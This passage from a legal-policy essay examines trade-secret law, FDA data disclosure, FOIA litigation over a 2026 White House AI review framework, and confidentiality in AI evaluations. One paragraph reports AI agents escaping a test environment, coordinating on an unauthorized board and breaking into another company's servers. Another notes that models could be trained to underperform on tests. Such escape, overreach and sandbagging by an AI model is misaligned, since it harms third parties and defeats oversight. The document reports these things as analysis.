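Other state laws, such as California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, avoid this fight by letting developers leave out trade secrets. Hattingh argues that such exemptions could make the problem worse later. If a state lets developers withhold trade secrets even when lives are at risk, companies will build their businesses around that rule. When the state tries to change it, a court may hold that the companies had a reasonable expectation of secrecy. Hattingh proposes a clause denying trade secret protection to information that the public needs in order to understand a catastrophic risk.

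The danger seems real but modest. In *Monsanto*, the Court protected data that the company had given the government in return for an express promise. A developer that redacts a paragraph of its own document has not given the government the redacted text, and permission to redact today is not a promise that redaction will be allowed next year. Hattingh's argument depends on *Reilly*, in which judges inferred an expectation from tradition. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, showed little sympathy for that approach in the Oregon case.

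The argument is stronger where a regulator receives the unredacted document and promises to keep it confidential, because that resembles the pesticide law of 1972. The drug companies rely on a similar promise in their petition against publishing FDA rejection letters. In either case, a legislature can easily protect itself by stating in the first version of the law that it may require publication later.

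### What the government would have to pay for

The Takings Clause prohibits less than companies sometimes imply. It lets the government take property for public use if it pays compensation, and in *Monsanto* the Court accepted both informing the public and avoiding duplicate research as public uses. A company making the property argument against the federal government can therefore normally obtain compensation but not block disclosure.

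States run a greater risk of having the law itself struck down. According to Musser, the First Circuit struck down the Massachusetts statute because it gave tobacco companies no way to claim compensation, and xAI makes the same complaint about AB 2013. The Supreme Court has since said, in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), that courts should generally not block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards, which may help the states. Musser advises copying the pesticide law and providing for arbitration, which makes a court unlikely to strike down the whole statute.

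The compensation owed for disclosure could still be high enough to deter it. A drug maker would be owed little for the disclosure that two tableting machines stood too close together, if a court awarded anything at all. But the weights of a frontier model could be worth billions of dollars, and there is no established method for valuing a training technique. A legislature that doesn't know how much it would owe might prefer not to publish. Musser notes that governments need not always pay when they act in an emergency, and that states have traditionally had more freedom when protecting public health, but no court has yet applied those exceptions to information about AI models.

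Advance notice avoids much of the expense. Under *Monsanto*, a law that specifies from the start which submitted information the regulator may publish, and when, gives companies little reason to expect otherwise. Such a law should be safest from legal challenge where the company gets something in return, such as a license, and where the information concerns a hazard of the product. Some scholars object that a company should not have to give up property rights to get a license, and *Horne* gives them some support. Notice also doesn't help with information that a company submitted under an earlier promise of confidentiality.

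The property argument doesn't prevent a regulator from demanding secrets and keeping them confidential. A developer that shows its test results to officials bound by section 1905 still owns a secret, and its competitors learn nothing. The argument is therefore much stronger against publication than against inspection, and companies that rely on it have reason to welcome a strong confidentiality law. But a legislature that wants to avoid paying compensation has to keep its promises of secrecy narrow, which may make companies less forthcoming with the regulator.

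## The case for publishing safety information

The legal scholars Morten and Kapczynski think regulators have already promised companies too much secrecy. They want the FDA to release the evidence about a drug's safety and effectiveness on the day it approves the drug, or soon after. That evidence would include the trial plans, the company's full trial reports, the FDA scientists' own reviews and, under tighter conditions, individual patient records. Morten later extended the argument to federal regulators in general, but he would still have them keep information secret if nobody could name a socially valuable use for it or if the likely harm to the company was especially high.

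### Whether agencies may already publish

The legal argument starts from the rule that an agency may release information it holds unless some law forbids it. *Chrysler* held that FOIA's exemptions do not forbid release, so the remaining possible obstacles are the agency's own statute, the Trade Secrets Act and the risk of having to pay compensation.

The FDA's own statute restricts publication less than the agency has sometimes assumed. Section 301(j) protects methods and processes, and according to Morten and Kapczynski, no court had applied it to data on safety or effectiveness. But in 1974 the FDA announced that it would treat section 301(j), section 1905 and Exemption 4 as covering the same information, because distinguishing them was impractical.

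To satisfy the Trade Secrets Act, the FDA would need a regulation based on a power Congress granted, as *Chrysler* requires. Morten and Kapczynski suggest two sources for that power. One is the FDA's general authority to make rules for the "efficient enforcement" of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The other is a 2007 law that requires the health department to run a website giving patients and doctors better information about drugs, and allows the Secretary to add other material. Congress said in a neighboring provision that it was not authorizing the release of trade secrets or confidential commercial information, but did not say so in the website provision.

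The 2007 law looks like the better basis, because Congress was at least thinking about releasing drug information when it passed the law. The Labor Department could not make a similar argument in *Chrysler*. But a provision about a website is weak support for publishing companies' trial data, and since 2024 federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

Morten has found some precedents. Since 2017, a federal rule has required companies to post the results of many trials of unapproved drugs on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database. Companies objected that this would violate the Trade Secrets Act, and the government replied that Congress had authorized it. But that rule had firmer support than the FDA's would, because Congress had expressly empowered the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to collect and post such results. A 1978 EPA rule lets the agency reveal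 pesticide formulas at public hearings. Nobody seems to have challenged it, probably because the EPA has never used it to give pesticide data directly to the public.

Morten found only one case since *Chrysler* in which a court stopped an agency from releasing alleged trade secrets on the agency's own initiative. In 1989 the Ninth Circuit barred the Navy from giving rival bidders a contractor's drawings of a part used to launch fighter planes from aircraft carriers. The rarity of such rulings is limited reassurance for regulators, because agencies that seldom publish trade secrets give courts few occasions to stop them.

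A company's compensation for released trade secrets depends largely on what the agency promised, so Morten advises agencies to stop assuring companies of secrecy. For the FDA, this would mean repealing the ban on disclosure in 21 CFR 20.61. A company can bring a takings claim, and it can also sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which several appeals courts have applied to officials' misuse of trade secrets. It can recover only money, and only after the release.

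Morten and Kapczynski limit their legal argument to approved drugs and accept that companies may have a stronger claim to confidentiality before approval. Their work therefore only indirectly supports the FDA's publication of rejection letters since 2025.

### Publishing to everyone, or only to researchers who accept limits

Under FOIA, an agency must either release a record to everyone or withhold it from everyone. Morten thinks this pushes officials toward secrecy. An agency that releases information on its own initiative can choose who receives it and on what terms.

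Regulators should make some information public. In 2016 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which regulates medical laboratories, published an inspection report on the blood-testing company Theranos. The company had claimed that trade secrets justified keeping the report confidential, and the agency at first blacked out references to its proprietary testing device. Once outside experts could read about the device, they judged it too unreliable for laboratory use. Theranos soon voided or revised tens of thousands of test results. Patients with wrong results needed to know, and the agency could not practically have asked each of them to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

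For more sensitive material, Morten proposes controlled access. Researchers would apply to the agency, explaining their qualifications, their research question and how they would keep the data secure. The agency would turn away competitors. Accepted researchers would sign an agreement not to share the data or use it commercially, and perhaps to report any danger they found. The agency could also keep the data on its own computers and let researchers analyze it without downloading it. In some cases the agency would only need to answer a question. If an environmental group wanted to know whether a fracking fluid contained a particular toxic chemical, the EPA could say whether it did, and how much, without revealing the rest of the recipe.

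Publishing safety information while keeping trade secrets confidential could work because safety researchers and competitors usually want different information from the same file. A company may still lose sales if a researcher finds a problem, but trade secret law does not protect it from that loss. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court said that if disclosed data reveal a product's harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the lost profits are not a taking of a trade secret.

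The record of such programs is good, but most were built to protect patients' privacy. NIH runs a repository of heart, lung and blood research data, which had led to more than 250 articles by 2016 without any reported misuse. A project at Yale, through which Johnson & Johnson shared data from more than 200 trials between 2014 and 2018, is a closer parallel. Morten and Kapczynski know of no harm to the company from competitors' use of the data. But Johnson & Johnson volunteered, and few companies do. When the FDA started a pilot program in 2018 to publish parts of companies' trial reports with their consent, only one company joined, and the agency ended it in 2020.

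Canadian law goes further, letting the drug regulator give outsiders unredacted business secrets for noncommercial projects that protect public health, normally on condition that they keep the secrets confidential. Morten describes how Peter Doshi, a medical researcher, used this law in 2018 to obtain unpublished data on the flu drug Tamiflu and on human papillomavirus vaccines. The Canadian Federal Court upheld his right to the data even though he did not sign a confidentiality agreement. The ruling helped researchers, but a company might conclude from it that a court can remove the conditions a regulator meant to place on sharing the company's secrets.

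Another weakness of controlled access is that it relies on a contract, as an NDA does. If a university researcher leaked the data, the agency could ban her from the program and sue her, but the criminal penalties in section 1905 would not apply to her. An AI regulator that let academics examine model weights would therefore want leaks by outsiders to be a crime, as they are under the Toxic Substances Control Act. It would also need a way for rejected applicants to appeal, since an agency that chooses who sees the data can exclude people who might find its mistakes.

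Drug companies mainly object that competitors would benefit from research they had not paid for. PhRMA told the FDA in 2010 that releasing raw trial data could cause "grave competitive harm" and weaken the incentive to develop drugs. Morten and Kapczynski reply that a competitor can rarely use the data to get a different drug approved, because even a small change in formula or dose may make the data irrelevant. A competitor with an identical drug could use the data, but the access agreement would forbid submitting them to the FDA.

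That answer is fair for the United States but weaker abroad, because foreign regulators set their own rules and an agreement binds only the people who sign it. Morten and Kapczynski think companies exaggerate this risk, and they know of no such misuse of the data that Europe's drug regulator has published. They also accept that a few parts of a trial, such as a new way of measuring a drug's effect, may be real trade secrets. They point out that no study has conclusively shown that keeping trial data secret encourages innovation. But the size of the effect is unknown, and it could still matter for some drugs.

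### What secrecy has hidden

Morten presents the FDA's response to Winthrop's contaminated sulfathiazole in 1941 as an example of publication done well. By the FDA's later count, the tablets killed or injured nearly 300 people. Winthrop had misled its customers, so they had little reason to suspect anything deadly. After the FDA's press release, the company reformed its manufacturing and replaced many of its executives. The FDA then required manufacturing controls throughout the industry, and these developed into the "good manufacturing practices" that drug makers follow today.

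The case is strong evidence that a company's concealment can endanger patients, but weaker evidence that the FDA had to publish details of the factory. Patients needed to know that the tablets might contain another drug, and they could have learned this without being told where the machines stood. The FDA could also have written its new rules from what its inspectors had seen. Publishing the details probably still helped, because it let other manufacturers check their factories at once and let the public see that Winthrop's explanation was false. Because the FDA did publish, the case cannot show how much harm the agency's silence would have done.

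Systematic comparisons show more about how often companies leave out unfavorable results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then searched the medical journals for each trial.

| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
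|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged that 51 percent had. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data, although each drug still did better than a placebo.

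Because Turner and colleagues compared two accounts of the same trials, there is little doubt that the journals gave too favorable a picture. The researchers could not tell whether companies had not submitted the negative trials or editors had rejected them. Nor does the study show that the FDA's confidentiality rules caused this, since the researchers were able to get the FDA's reviews from its website and through FOIA. Most doctors did not read those reviews. The study is therefore better evidence for requiring companies to report every trial, and for making the FDA's reviews easier to find and use, than for releasing confidential data.

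*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie and colleagues, 2015) came closer to testing the effect of official secrecy. Lurie and colleagues worked at the FDA, so they could compare 61 complete response letters from 2008 to 2013, which were then confidential, with the companies' press releases. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in 13 more the release matched nothing in the letter. The press releases included 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14 percent. In 32 letters the FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, and 19 of the companies disclosed this. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one of the companies mentioned it.

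The 14 percent figure makes companies look worse than it should, because it gives the same weight to a small technical request as to a serious danger, and nobody expects a press release to repeat a whole letter. The omitted deaths are much harder to excuse. The FDA's secrecy clearly mattered here, since outsiders could not check a company's statements without the letter. But companies chose what to omit, and the study does not show what they would have disclosed if they had expected the FDA to publish. Researchers could now test this by comparing press releases from before and after September 2025. Lurie and colleagues also did not measure harm to patients. Doctors could not prescribe drugs that the FDA had rejected, so the people most at risk were probably those in trials of the same drug or similar ones.

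Morten and Kapczynski rely mainly on cases of individual drugs to show harm to patients. Merck earned about $2 billion a year from the painkiller Vioxx before withdrawing it because it caused heart attacks and strokes. By one estimate, the drug caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious cardiac events in the United States. Researchers later combined the results of its trials and found signs of the danger in data that the FDA had held for nearly three and a half years before the withdrawal.

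The Vioxx case shows what outsiders might have found, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for. The FDA had the data and did not act in time, so poor analysis was at least as much to blame as secrecy. But this is also a reason to publish, because other people might have noticed what the FDA missed. In 2005, independent researchers found a heart risk that the FDA's advisers had missed in muraglitazar, a diabetes drug still awaiting approval.

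### Misread data and the cost of redaction

If more people can access raw data, more people can also misread them. Morten and Kapczynski explain how companies misread data from their own trials. By the usual statistical standard, about one in twenty comparisons will seem to show an effect even if there is none, so anyone who tries enough comparisons will find something. This was part of what went wrong with Paxil, an antidepressant that doctors prescribed to children more than two million times a year. The trial failed on every outcome the researchers had planned to measure, but they reported other outcomes that looked better. Independent researchers discovered this when they got the data, which also clearly showed a risk of suicide.

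An outsider could also misread the data and frighten patients away from a useful drug. The FDA could reduce this risk by asking researchers to submit an analysis plan before they see the data, and by publishing the plan with the results. It can require this of people who apply for access but not of everyone who downloads a file, so the danger of misreading is a better argument for controlled access than for secrecy. Checking a trial properly also takes time and skill, and Morten and Kapczynski think public funding for it may have to grow.

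Redaction is also expensive, though estimates vary widely. In 2001 the FDA put the cost of redacting one application to test a new drug at about $124,000. A 2020 National Academies report estimated that preparing the patient data from a single trial costs $3,000 to $4,000. The two estimates cover different work, so the cost of the proposal is uncertain. Morten and Kapczynski would make companies do the redacting, as regulators in Europe and Canada do, and let the FDA reject submissions with too much redacted. They also expect savings on FOIA requests, which cost the FDA $305 million between 2008 and 2017.

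Making companies redact their own files moves most of the work off the agency, but it also lets them decide first what to hide. FDA staff would still have to check the redactions, and the EPA's experience with chemicals suggests that companies would claim too much as confidential and that staff would fall behind on the checks. Controlled access would help here as well, because, as Morten points out, an agency may not need to redact a document line by line if the only people who will see it have promised not to misuse it.

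### Two proposals for AI laws

Hattingh applies similar reasoning to documents that AI developers publish themselves. The four state bills Hattingh examined in 2025 would have required developers to publish everything except trade secrets from their plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. These bills were drafts, so the criticisms may not apply to the laws that states later enacted.

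Hattingh's first proposal is a public-interest limit. A developer could not use trade secrecy to redact information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the developer is managing it. The developer could still redact it for another reason, such as national security, and the law could expressly keep model weights secret. The developer might have to reveal the basic idea behind a new safety test if nobody could judge the model's safety without it, even if competitors could then copy the test.

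The second proposal would let the state contest redactions. The developer would send its redactions, with reasons, to the state's attorney general. If the attorney general disagreed with a redaction, the developer could defend it or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish a corrected version. The bills were weaker. All except California's let the attorney general ask for the unredacted document but did not explain what the attorney general could do with it. The Michigan and Illinois bills would also have required a yearly audit, but the developer would have chosen the auditor, who might have had little interest in arguing about trade secrets.

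Hattingh considers the public-interest limit more important, because it would warn developers from the start not to expect complete secrecy. It would probably achieve little without the second proposal, because developers would decide for themselves what the public needed to know and would have an interest in disclosing less. The attorney general's office would also need technical staff, since a lawyer can't easily tell whether a missing paragraph about a safety test matters.

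Neither proposal affects what a developer leaves out when writing its plan. Hattingh notes that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include in these plans and how to word it, and presents this as a reason why the public-interest limit would not burden them much. But a developer that expects the state to contest a redaction can use the same freedom to avoid the limit by writing a vaguer plan with nothing to redact, unless the law specifies in some detail what the plan must contain.

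## The case for classification and the case for private agreements

Even people who want AI developers to publish more accept that some findings should stay secret. Hattingh's proposed limit on redactions would still let a developer withhold information for national security reasons. Results from tests of a model's ability to attack computers are an obvious candidate. An evaluator might give the model a copy of widely used software with an unfixed flaw and record whether the model finds the flaw and breaks in. Anyone who read the full results would learn which attacks work, which model is good at them, and perhaps which systems are still open to attack.

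Two further arguments support classifying such tests. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if a high score would bring government scrutiny. Agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) also know things about foreign hackers that they could not put into a public test.

Others would leave secrecy to contracts between developers and whoever tests their models, mainly because contracts are quick and both sides agree to them. In 2026 the US government relied on both classification and contracts.

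### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3(a) requires several agencies to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides whether a model has reached the threshold, after consulting other officials.

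Under Section 3(b), the same agencies must design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait more than 30 days. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq.

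The order makes this access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements." These cover most of a developer's likely worries, but the order does not define "appropriate", set a penalty for leaks or give anyone a right enforceable in court. A developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on section 1905, on any agreement it had signed, or, for test results that officials had classified, on the laws that protect classified information. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal computer systems could make those systems a target.

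The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license or permit, so officials cannot use it to demand a model. But events that month might well have convinced a developer that refusing a voluntary review was unwise. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive, and Anthropic suspended access to its two most advanced models worldwide. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. At about the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted.

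### A rulebook for companies only

On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not describe it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and the threshold were classified but the framework was not. An unnamed official said that although the framework was unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The next day, officials went through the framework with companies they had invited. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

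Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended those meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing for the framework's text, collects the press reports. The framework covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but it apparently defines neither standard clearly. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, and the company's own employees would have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model.

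These are sensible precautions, but many developers can't read them, as they would want to before handing over a model worth billions of dollars. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that companies outside the briefings might stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. Even the invited companies have no copy to consult. They had sent back edits to a draft, but by September they were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A promise of confidentiality can hardly reassure a company that has never seen its wording.

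The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) left open whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else. Supporters of classification therefore have to defend the decision with little explanation from the officials who made it.

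### Thirty records, all withheld

Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA on August 7 and sued the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and three other agencies on September 1. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group made clear that it wanted the scheme's procedure, participants and legal authority, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

By mid-September the group had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration set up under the same order.

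ONCD replied for all four defendants on October 30. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and refused to release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the attached index, which lists each record and the reasons for withholding it.

| Withheld record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
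| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (privileged government documents) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have a model early, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (trade secrets and confidential commercial information) |

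The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

The national security claim is awkward for the government, at least for the framework itself. Exemption 1 protects only properly classified records, and an official had called the framework unclassified in August. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a record after someone requests it under FOIA, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. If that happened here, the government should be able to say who classified it and when. If the framework was classified all along, officials should not have shown it to company staff who lacked clearances. ONCD wrote that disclosure could cause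 "grave damage" to national security, which does not quite match the wording for any of the three classification levels ("damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage").

ONCD based its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. The government's own rules for reviewing models do not seem to be information of that kind. The Act is also an unreliable basis for long-term secrecy, because it lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025 and was due to expire again on September 30, 2026, unless Congress extended it. A senior official said that without the Act, GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged."

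Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order much better than the framework. It covers advice and drafts, so that officials can discuss a decision frankly before making it, but the framework was finished and companies were expected to follow it. (The government cited the draft order as its record of the legal authority for both programs. If that is the only such record, Protect Democracy has some reason to wonder how carefully anyone examined the question.)

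The government's best claim concerns trade secrets and commercial information. It said that the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. Under *Argus Leader*, the developers would not have to show that releasing the lists would harm them. If Exemption 4 applies, section 1905 probably forbids officials to release the names without other authority. But the government had approved these partners, and the public has an interest in knowing whom it favored. When the FDA faced much the same question about its rejection letters, it argued that its own decisions did not belong to the company, which is the opposite of the government's position here.

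### Whether outsiders can judge the review

Groups on both the left and the right have opposed the secrecy. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework. They accepted that he might have good reasons to withhold parts of it, but they wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure, partly because Congress was considering AI legislation. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. Stan (2026) made the same point that day in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

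The most useful criticism comes from *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), because De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and keep some of its methods classified. She bases her approach on export control. For decades the government has published the thresholds at which encryption or computer hardware needs a license, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A company could work out whether the rules applied to it without learning how the government would test its product.

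De Mooy would ask whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress can find out:

- what brings a model under review
- how long a review can last, and what happens when the time runs out
- who chooses the organizations that get early access, and how
- how a developer can contest a decision
- what the public will learn, and when

Officials could answer all of these without revealing a test question, and some of the answers matter a good deal to developers. De Mooy wants developers to be free to release a model when the time runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to restrict it. About 100 organizations had early access by August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

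The comparison with export controls is weaker on the first question. Anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, but there is no equally simple measure of how dangerous a model is. Some laws and bills set a threshold for the computing power used in training, but De Mooy concedes that developers can stay below the threshold or improve a model afterwards without crossing it. The government could publish a less precise description of the capabilities that worry it. For example, it could announce that it will review any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. This would give developers fair warning while revealing almost nothing to attackers.

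Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reviewers are competent. The Brennan Center notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies in charge of setting up the tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Congressional Research Service lists other ways the review could fail: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. If the results stay secret, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test was poor.

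The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests models, had been sharing some of its findings with the public. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told it to stop. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links the instruction to growing concern that models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to leave dangerous details out of a report, but not to stop saying which models the government has tested, how long the testing took and whether it found a serious problem.

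The critics' case is strong against the secret framework but much weaker against secret tests, which few of them oppose.

### Testing by agreement

Before the order, the government got access to models mainly by asking companies for it. In 2024 the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. In May 2026 the department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). CAISI oversees the tests, and an interagency group carries them out. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the group draws on the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, and has not disclosed its benchmarks.

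These agreements combine contract and statutory confidentiality. The company chooses to take part, but the government's testers are federal employees, so section 1905 applies to them whatever the agreement says. The public gets less from these agreements. The Congressional Research Service notes that those with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and that not every frontier developer had signed one.

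Developers also make agreements with private evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without human help. These agreements don't require legislation, and the two sides can fit the terms to each evaluation, whereas a statute has to be written for every company and model at once. For example, a contract can give three researchers access to one model for two weeks, on the developer's own computers, and forbid them to copy anything. Consent also avoids the takings problem, because a company that shares its secrets under a contract can't easily claim that the government has taken them.

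The best evidence for private agreements comes from an incident in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and that some 700 of them had joined the attack. The researchers published their analysis on August 26, about six weeks after the incident and the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report. By comparison, Protect Democracy waited twelve weeks before its FOIA request for a seven-page framework was refused.

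OpenAI's openness was impressive, but it had unusual reasons to be open. The victim was another company, which knew about the attack, and people would have doubted any account OpenAI gave on its own. A developer that discovers a problem nobody else has noticed faces much less pressure to invite outsiders in.

### The company sets the terms

METR's report on GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how the terms can work. METR evaluated the model under an NDA. OpenAI let METR see the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model, which METR could not have learned from testing alone. Because this information was sensitive, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said it did not apply to the other reports on its website.

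A company that reveals more to an evaluator will naturally want more control over what the evaluator publishes, and it may have no bad motive. But the best-informed evaluations may then also be the ones the company can most easily censor, and readers will know about this control only if the evaluator is allowed to mention it. An evaluator also has to consider its future access. If it publishes something embarrassing, the developer does not need to sue, because it can decline to invite the evaluator to test the next model.

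The evaluator also depends on the developer's employees, who answer its questions under their own confidentiality duties. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust," and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

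The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the reason given was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI had authorized them to say. A company is entitled to discipline people who disclose its secrets, even to a friendly outsider. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dispute shows a weakness of private agreements. OpenAI decided what its staff could tell the evaluator, investigated whether they had said more than that, and chose the punishment. Other employees may now answer METR's questions more cautiously, whatever OpenAI intended.

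Federal law gives people in this position some protection, but only for confidential disclosures. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress added in 2016, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same immunity covers a secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can still sue a person who never got the notice, but cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the federal trade secrets statute.

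Suppose an engineer thinks that a developer has lied to a federal agency about a model's safeguards. Lying to an agency can be a crime, so section 1833(b) would let the engineer send the agency the confidential test results that prove it without facing a trade secrets lawsuit. The section would not apply if the engineer sent the results to METR or a newspaper, because neither is a government official. It also would not apply if the engineer thought the model was dangerous but had no reason to suspect that anyone had broken the law, which will often be the case in a field with few binding rules.

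The immunity also has limits. It applies to liability under trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of an NDA, although a court could well refuse to enforce a contract that forbids reporting a crime. It does not excuse obtaining the material unlawfully or disclosing classified information to an official who lacks clearance. And it does not stop the company from firing the person, so protection against that has to come from other laws, such as the whistleblower provisions in California's SB 53.

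## The case for a confidentiality statute for AI regulators

A confidentiality statute modeled on drug and chemical law would require AI developers to submit specified information to a regulator, such as the full results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Neither classification nor a contract obliges developers to tell a regulator anything. Under the statute, it would be a crime for officials, or any outside experts they consulted, to reveal a developer's secrets without authority. The regulator would also check whether information that developers marked as secret deserved protection.

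Confidentiality rules and limits on trade secret claims depend on each other. A developer can fairly object to describing its training methods to people who are free to repeat them, and the public has a fair complaint if the developer can hide whatever it likes by calling it a trade secret.

### Who has proposed it

Many people have called for an FDA for AI, but few have explained how it should handle secrets. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list several such proposals, including one that emeritus professor Gary Marcus made at a congressional hearing in 2023. They call the FDA's method "approval regulation," in which the regulator requires tests and can veto the product. Among the conditions they list that make it work for drugs is the regulator's ability to observe a company's tests, which assumes that the company gives officials and outside experts access to information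 about the product. The list does not include a confidentiality law, although the FDA has always worked under one.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven sets of American security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Its strictest option for AI would require developers of high-risk models to submit security plans and quarterly risk reports to a new institute in the Commerce Department, which would also inspect the developers. The paper lists capable leadership, security requirements, verification and enforcement as the four elements such a system needs, but does not include legal protection for what companies submit.

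*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), comes closer. It would require the largest developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, and to report any material change within four business days. Government examiners would test models and inspect safety practices. ARI wants security controls that match the sensitivity of the filings, protection for trade secrets under FOIA's exemptions, and limits on examiners taking jobs with the companies they examine. The proposal would penalize developers for knowingly false filings, but it does not specify a penalty for examiners who leak the confidential reports.

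Developers have also made proposals. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, override the states, and strengthen CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. It would presumably carry over those laws' treatment of secrets. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics' objections concerned the lack of standards for evaluators and how hard it would be to block a dangerous model, not confidentiality.

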